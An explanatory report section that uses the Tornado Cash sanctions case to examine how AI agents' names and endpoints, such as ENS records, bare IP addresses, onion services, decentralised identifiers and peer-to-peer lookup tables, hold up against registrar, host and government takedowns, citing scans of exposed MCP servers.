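The clearest test of a blockchain name under government pressure is the case of Tornado Cash, a financial service that uses Ethereum contracts to mix users' cryptocurrency and hide where it came from. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put it on its sanctions list because criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. This made it illegal for Americans to deal with it.

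Companies reacted within days. The website at tornado.cash went offline, though a registrar didn't necessarily suspend the domain, since a host or the developers could have taken the site down. GitHub removed the project's code. Infura and Alchemy began refusing requests to the contracts, so many wallets could no longer reach the contracts with their usual settings. Users could still reach them by switching to another access provider or running their own node.

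The ENS name tornadocash.eth remained and led to a copy of the website on IPFS, which people could open with software that supports ENS or through a gateway. A gateway run by an American company faced much the same legal risk as Infura and could have blocked that one name. It is unclear how consistently gateways blocked it, but people were still using the site through several of them in early 2024.

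Tornado Cash's token holders, who vote on changes to the service, approved a proposal in which a developer had hidden malicious code. For almost two months, the IPFS version of the site sent the attacker's server users' deposit records, which are enough to withdraw the money. No registrar could have stopped the theft of these records by suspending tornadocash.eth.

The contracts kept running throughout, because their developers had given up the ability to change them. Some of the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks left out transactions involving Tornado Cash. At the peak, in November 2022, more than 70 per cent of new blocks came through services that excluded them. This caused only a short delay. If one block in four includes such transactions, the average wait is four blocks, or 48 seconds. The operator of a sanctioned agent updating an ENS record or an ERC-8004 entry could expect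 a similar wait.

An agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash in other ways. Tornado Cash does its main work in contracts that run on thousands of computers at once, while the translation agent runs on a server and calls another company's language model. If the US sanctioned the agent's operator, an American hosting company or model provider would have to stop serving the operator, and the ENS name would then lead to an agent that couldn't translate anything.

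In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can change are not property that it can block. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. Access providers and gateways could then serve it again without breaking those sanctions, but the delisting didn't oblige any company to restore a website, an account or a connection. The criminal cases continued, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on two more serious charges.

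The court's reasoning may protect agents' records less. The holder of an ENS name can edit its records, and an ERC-8004 registry may have an owner who can replace its code, so a government could argue that both are property under someone's control.

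## Raw IP addresses, onion services and key-based identifiers

An ENS name or an ERC-8004 entry often leads to an https address at an ordinary domain, which a registrar can suspend. An operator can also leave out the domain and give clients the server's IP address or an identifier calculated from a cryptographic key. Domain registrars and registries have no power over either, but the hosting company can still shut down the machine the agent runs on.

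### Who controls an IP address

Suppose the translation agent's server has the address 192.0.2.1, and a customer has stored https://192.0.2.1/mcp instead of the URL with the domain name. The customer's client connects without a DNS lookup, so a hold on example.com doesn't affect it. Other parties can still act:

| Party | What it can do | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | Stop the server or take back its address | Nobody, if the server has one customer |
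| The host's network providers | Discard traffic to the address, or disconnect the host | Nobody, or all the host's customers |
| The holder of the address block, if the host leases it | End the lease | Usually the users of at least 256 addresses |
| The address registry for that part of the world | Change or withdraw the block's registration | Everyone in the block |

Of these four, only the hosting company can stop the program itself. Network providers can isolate it, as happened in 2008 when the main providers for McColo, a hosting company, stopped carrying its traffic.

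The last two parties can't easily act against a single agent. Networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and most ignore IPv4 blocks of fewer than 256 addresses. Address registries don't carry the traffic. In 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to lock its entries for four blocks linked to the DNSChanger malware. The lock prevented changes to the entries but did not stop traffic to the addresses.

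Blocking even one address can affect bystanders. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report from Censys, which scans the whole internet, mentions one address with 177 MCP services.

It can also be hard to find the right company to complain to. Public records name the holder of the address block, who may not know the agent's operator. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) describes this problem for industrial equipment on mobile networks, where the records often name the telecommunications company instead of the equipment's owner.

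### What clients accept

Neither A2A nor MCP limits endpoints to domain names. A client that knows only an agent's IP address can request its agent card at https://192.0.2.1/.well-known/agent-card.json. MCP's login files can also be at IP addresses.

Some client software is stricter. mcp-remote, a program that connects local MCP clients to remote servers, rejects unencrypted http addresses outside the user's own machine unless the user allows them. By default, then, it can't use a server on a bare IP address that has no certificate. Claude connects to customers' MCP servers from Anthropic's computers, so it can't reach private addresses, which work only inside a home or office network.

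*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) presents a tool that checks agent cards for signs of manipulation, including private addresses. There appears to be no published list of clients that reject public numeric addresses.

### Certificates for IP addresses

The translation agent's certificate is for translate.example.com. A client that uses the URL https://192.0.2.1/mcp looks for 192.0.2.1 in the certificate, doesn't find it and refuses to connect. The operator therefore needs a certificate that lists that IP address.

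Let's Encrypt has offered certificates for IP addresses to everyone since January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives their lifetime as 160 hours, just under a week. Let's Encrypt (2025) requires these certificates to be short-lived, so operators can't choose a longer lifetime. Addresses can change hands quickly, as Stackscale's *Let's Encrypt Opens the Door to HTTPS by IP* explains, and a long-lived certificate could outlast its holder's control of the address. Some commercial CAs also issue certificates for IP addresses and are allowed to make them valid for up to 200 days, the general limit.

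Issuing these certificates doesn't involve the DNS. Let's Encrypt (2025) notes that applicants can't use the test that relies on a DNS record, and that a CA can't check CAA records for an IP address. The operator therefore can't publish a record that limits which CAs may issue certificates for the address. To test an applicant, the CA connects to the address and looks for its token there, so whoever receives the traffic for 192.0.2.1 can pass.

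If the host takes back 192.0.2.1 and gives it to another customer, that customer can get a valid certificate for it within minutes. The agent's old clients might then connect to that customer's server without any warning and send it their access tokens. Something similar happens after a domain lapses, but it can happen much faster with an IP address.

### Trusting one known key

A client doesn't need a CA if it already knows the server's public key. The translation agent's operator could give each customer a hash of the key, *p*, when they sign up. If H is the hash function, the client accepts a server's key *k* only if

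H(*k*) = *p*

and the server proves that it has the matching private key. This is key pinning. SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers, normally works in a similar way. It stores a server's key on the first visit and warns the user if the key later changes.

Pinning removes the CA's power over the connection and prevents the mix-up with a reassigned address, because the new customer doesn't have the private key. But if someone steals the key, no CA can help, and the operator has to tell every client to stop trusting it. If the operator loses the only copy of the key, clients reject the server until they have stored a new hash. Browsers once let websites ask for pinning, but Google removed the feature from Chrome, partly because sites could lock out their own visitors by mistake.

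The hosting company may also be able to copy the private key from the machine. Investigators who seize the server could then answer at the same address with that key, and clients that rely on pinning would accept the connection.

### How many servers answer on a bare address

Censys began scanning for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Its software completes the protocol's opening exchange and lists a server's tools without running them. By 28 April, Censys had found 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses. Of these services, 7,697 (61.5 per cent) answered on the bare IP address and 4,823 needed a hostname. The total had passed 21,000 by 6 May, though much of this rise was probably because the scan was new.

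The 61.5 per cent of MCP servers counted as working on a bare address may include some that also have a domain name. The translation agent's server, for example, would be included if it answered requests for both 192.0.2.1 and translate.example.com. The scan can also miss servers that need a hostname Censys doesn't know, and leaves out servers whose login system hides their tools.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two databases of internet-connected systems and found 28,715 candidates. They confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers, then manually checked 100 of these and found one false positive. Of the 1,118 servers they examined further, 387 were duplicates, for instance because one server was listed under both a domain and an IP address.

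GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* describes a smaller scan, from June 2026, of servers running one popular kind of web software. The scan found 2,305 open MCP servers, or 2,045 after removing duplicates. The server name news-extractor appeared 260 times, 258 of them on a single company's network.

Hosting is fairly concentrated. The eight networks with the most services in the Censys scan belong to seven companies, led by Amazon, and account for 5,183 services, or 41 per cent. A complaint to one of these companies could therefore be useful even when the agent has no domain.

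There is no comparable count for A2A. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Their method couldn't find cards on bare IP addresses, and it would probably have missed the translation agent's card because that card is on a subdomain.

### Accident or choice

None of these scans measured how many operators meant to put their servers on the public internet. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55 per cent of the servers they confirmed had no authentication, and most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations. One was an internal customer database with more than 5,000 records, which its owner had exposed by mistake.

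Software settings cause some of these accidents. Aikido (2025) reports that versions 0.8.0 to 1.9.0 of the Python package for MCP accepted connections from other machines by default, even when a developer meant to run the server only locally. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that OpenClaw's gateway often ends up on the public internet because of a configuration error, a move to a cloud server or the user's own choice.

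Estimates of the number of exposed OpenClaw agents vary widely. *ASTELD* cites a report of more than 500,000 in late March 2026. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March. The lower figure includes only systems that Censys confirmed as live OpenClaw agents, so it is probably closer to the real number for that day.

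Much of what scanners find on bare addresses therefore seems to be unfinished or exposed by accident. The scans provide no evidence that many operators chose a bare address to avoid registrars, though they couldn't have detected that motive. An operator who used a bare address to stay unnoticed would probably fail. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP servers and found that strangers were looking for them there.

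### When the host removes the server

Suppose the hosting company removes the translation agent's server and takes back 192.0.2.1. The operator starts the agent on another company's machine, which has a different address. Clients that use translate.example.com can reconnect within about five minutes after the operator updates the DNS record. The operator no longer controls 192.0.2.1, so clients that have only that address can't get the new one from it.

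If the 120 customers with a stored URL had all stored the IP address instead, they wouldn't have to change anything after a domain hold, but each would have to update the address whenever the server moved. That would take as much work as replacing a suspended domain name. Pinning lets customers verify the new server once they have its address, but it doesn't help them find it.

Large companies sometimes hold their own address blocks and can move them to another host. Small operators normally use their host's addresses and lose them when they leave.

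MCP servers may move or close often. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 live servers in a July 2026 test, and 41.6 per cent of them were missing from the next test about three days later. Some may have moved or been offline only briefly, and others may have been experiments. The sample also included servers at ordinary hostnames, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long bare addresses last.

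### Onion services

Tor is a network of volunteers' computers, called relays, that hides who is communicating with whom. An onion service is a server that people reach through Tor at an address ending in .onion. The address contains the service's entire public key (32 bytes), a checksum (2 bytes) and a version number (1 byte). These 35 bytes are written as 56 characters, each encoding 5 bits.

A connection works roughly like this:

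1. The service chooses several relays as contact points and publishes a signed list of them on other relays, which act as a directory.
2. The client calculates from the onion address which relays have the list, and downloads it.
3. The client chooses another relay as a meeting point and tells the service about it through one of the contact points.
4. Both sides connect to the meeting point, and the service proves that it has the private key for the address.

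No registrar or CA is involved in an onion address, and nobody can put it on hold. The relays in the directory change regularly, and their operators can't identify the service a list belongs to unless they already have its address. If the translation agent used an onion service and its host removed the server, the operator could restart it elsewhere with the same key, and clients would find it at the same address.

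The hosting company can still stop an onion service's server, but a victim can't tell which company to ask, because Tor hides the server's IP address. Investigators have to find the machine through a mistake by the operator, an informant or a flaw in the software.

Police who take control of an onion service's servers may gain more than they would from a domain seizure. In June 2017, Dutch police took over Hansa, an illegal market at an onion address, and ran it for about a month while they collected information on its users. Visitors continued to reach the market at its usual address because the police controlled its servers.

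The main obstacle for an ordinary agent is that standard networking libraries can't connect to a .onion address, so each client needs Tor software and the settings to use it. Traffic usually passes through six relays, which makes the connection slower. People can't easily remember or check a 56-character address, so they depend on whoever gave it to them. The address lets a client verify that the server has a particular key, but doesn't identify the operator.

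A2A also makes onion services harder to use, because it requires https in production even though Tor already encrypts the connection. Only a few public CAs issue certificates for .onion addresses. No agent network appears to use onion services at scale.

### Decentralised identifiers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has defined a format called the decentralised identifier (DID). A DID starts with "did:" and the name of a method, which determines how a client gets the public key and other details. Some methods depend on a domain, even though the identifiers are called decentralised.

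A did:key identifier contains the public key itself, so a client with a small software library can read it without contacting anyone. Nobody can remove or change it, and checking it takes almost no time. But it contains no network address, so the client has to get the agent's endpoint from somewhere else, and whoever supplies the endpoint can withhold it. The operator can't mark a stolen key as revoked, or replace it without changing the identifier. Like an onion address, the identifier is hard for people to read and doesn't show who the operator is.

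*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) describes the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), another system for connecting agents, as a way to route messages between agents without a centralised registry. ANP's DID method, did:wba, nevertheless relies on the DNS. For example, the identifier did:wba:example.com:alice, which ybdesire copied from ANP's guide in *did:wba format example is incompatible with did document example*, contains the domain example.com. An ANP software kit builds the identity file from a hostname, and a W3C Community Group text says that clients can authenticate a service by its domain name and TLS.

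If the translation agent used did:wba:example.com:translate, a service would download the agent's public key from example.com to verify it. A hold or seizure would therefore affect this simple form of identifier much as it affects an agent card's signing key.

*The did:web Identity Method for the Agent Enrollment Protocol* (Kavian, 2026) proposes that services verify agents with a similar method, did:web, which also publishes the identity file over https. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* describes a variant that adds a verifiable history of changes. With this variant, the new holder of a seized domain controls the file's location but does not gain the keys needed to sign the next change. Clients still need the domain to download the file, unless someone else has kept a copy.

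Domains make these identifiers easy to read and to publish with ordinary web software. There appears to be no public count of working agents that use did:key, did:web or did:wba, so it is unclear whether any of these methods is used at large scale.

### Peer-to-peer lookup tables

An identifier such as did:key needs a directory that gives the agent's current address. Peer-to-peer networks can provide one by spreading the entries over many computers in a distributed hash table. Each computer and each entry has a number, and the entry goes to the computers whose numbers are closest to its own. A common design defines the distance between two numbers as

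d(*a*, *b*) = *a* XOR *b*

where XOR compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The distance between 1011 and 1001, for example, is 0010.

To find an entry, a client asks a computer it already knows, which replies with others that are closer to the entry's number. Each step roughly halves the remaining distance. In a network of a million computers, a lookup takes at most about 20 steps (log₂ 1,000,000), and usually fewer because each computer knows many others. It can still take several seconds, much longer than an ordinary DNS query.

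No company can delete the entry everywhere, but entries don't last unless someone renews them. In the table used by BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, computers may drop a signed entry after two hours, so an operator who stops renewing it soon disappears from the directory. An ERC-8004 entry remains without renewal.

An attacker can also hide an entry by running many computers whose numbers are close to the entry's and not returning it when asked. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on IPFS. Signing the entry prevents forgery but doesn't force computers to return it.

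A new client needs software that can join the network and the address of at least one computer already in it. The software usually includes a list of such addresses, some of which use ordinary domain names. If those domains stopped working, clients already connected could continue, but new ones might need another address to join.

AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that Cisco started, uses a distributed hash table in its directory of agents. Clients use the table to find servers that have descriptions of agents with a particular skill. There appear to be no published figures on how many agents rely on it. The agents' endpoints may still be at ordinary domains.

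### Protection for lawful and harmful operators

The case for these designs rests on suspensions that had little to do with harm, such as Namecheap's action against the Russian developer. An IP address or onion address would have let his customers reach his services despite the suspension. The BBC publishes its news at an onion address so people can read it in countries that block its website. An operator in a country where the government controls the registrars may have a similar reason to avoid using a registrar.

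The same protection removes a remedy for victims. Someone who receives false invoices from an agent without a domain can't complain to a registrar, and if the agent uses an onion service, its host is hidden too. A registrar can lift a wrongful hold when it admits its mistake, but victims of a harmful agent may have no equivalent remedy until somebody finds the machine it runs on.

These methods also help some operators more than others, because the client has to cooperate. The translation agent's operator would have to persuade 200 customers to install Tor or store a key, and many would probably choose a competitor. A criminal who controls the programs at both ends doesn't have to persuade anyone. In August 2013, a botnet known as Mevade began to use Tor on infected computers whose owners hadn't chosen to install it, and Tor's daily users rose from about one million to more than five million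 within weeks.

A group of AI agents under one operator would be more like the botnet than the translation service, because the operator could give them all the same software so that they could find one another without domains. A lawful company might do this to keep its agents working if a registrar makes a mistake, and a criminal might do it to survive a takedown. Agents that seek customers among strangers gain much less, because most of those customers' programs can use only ordinary web addresses.
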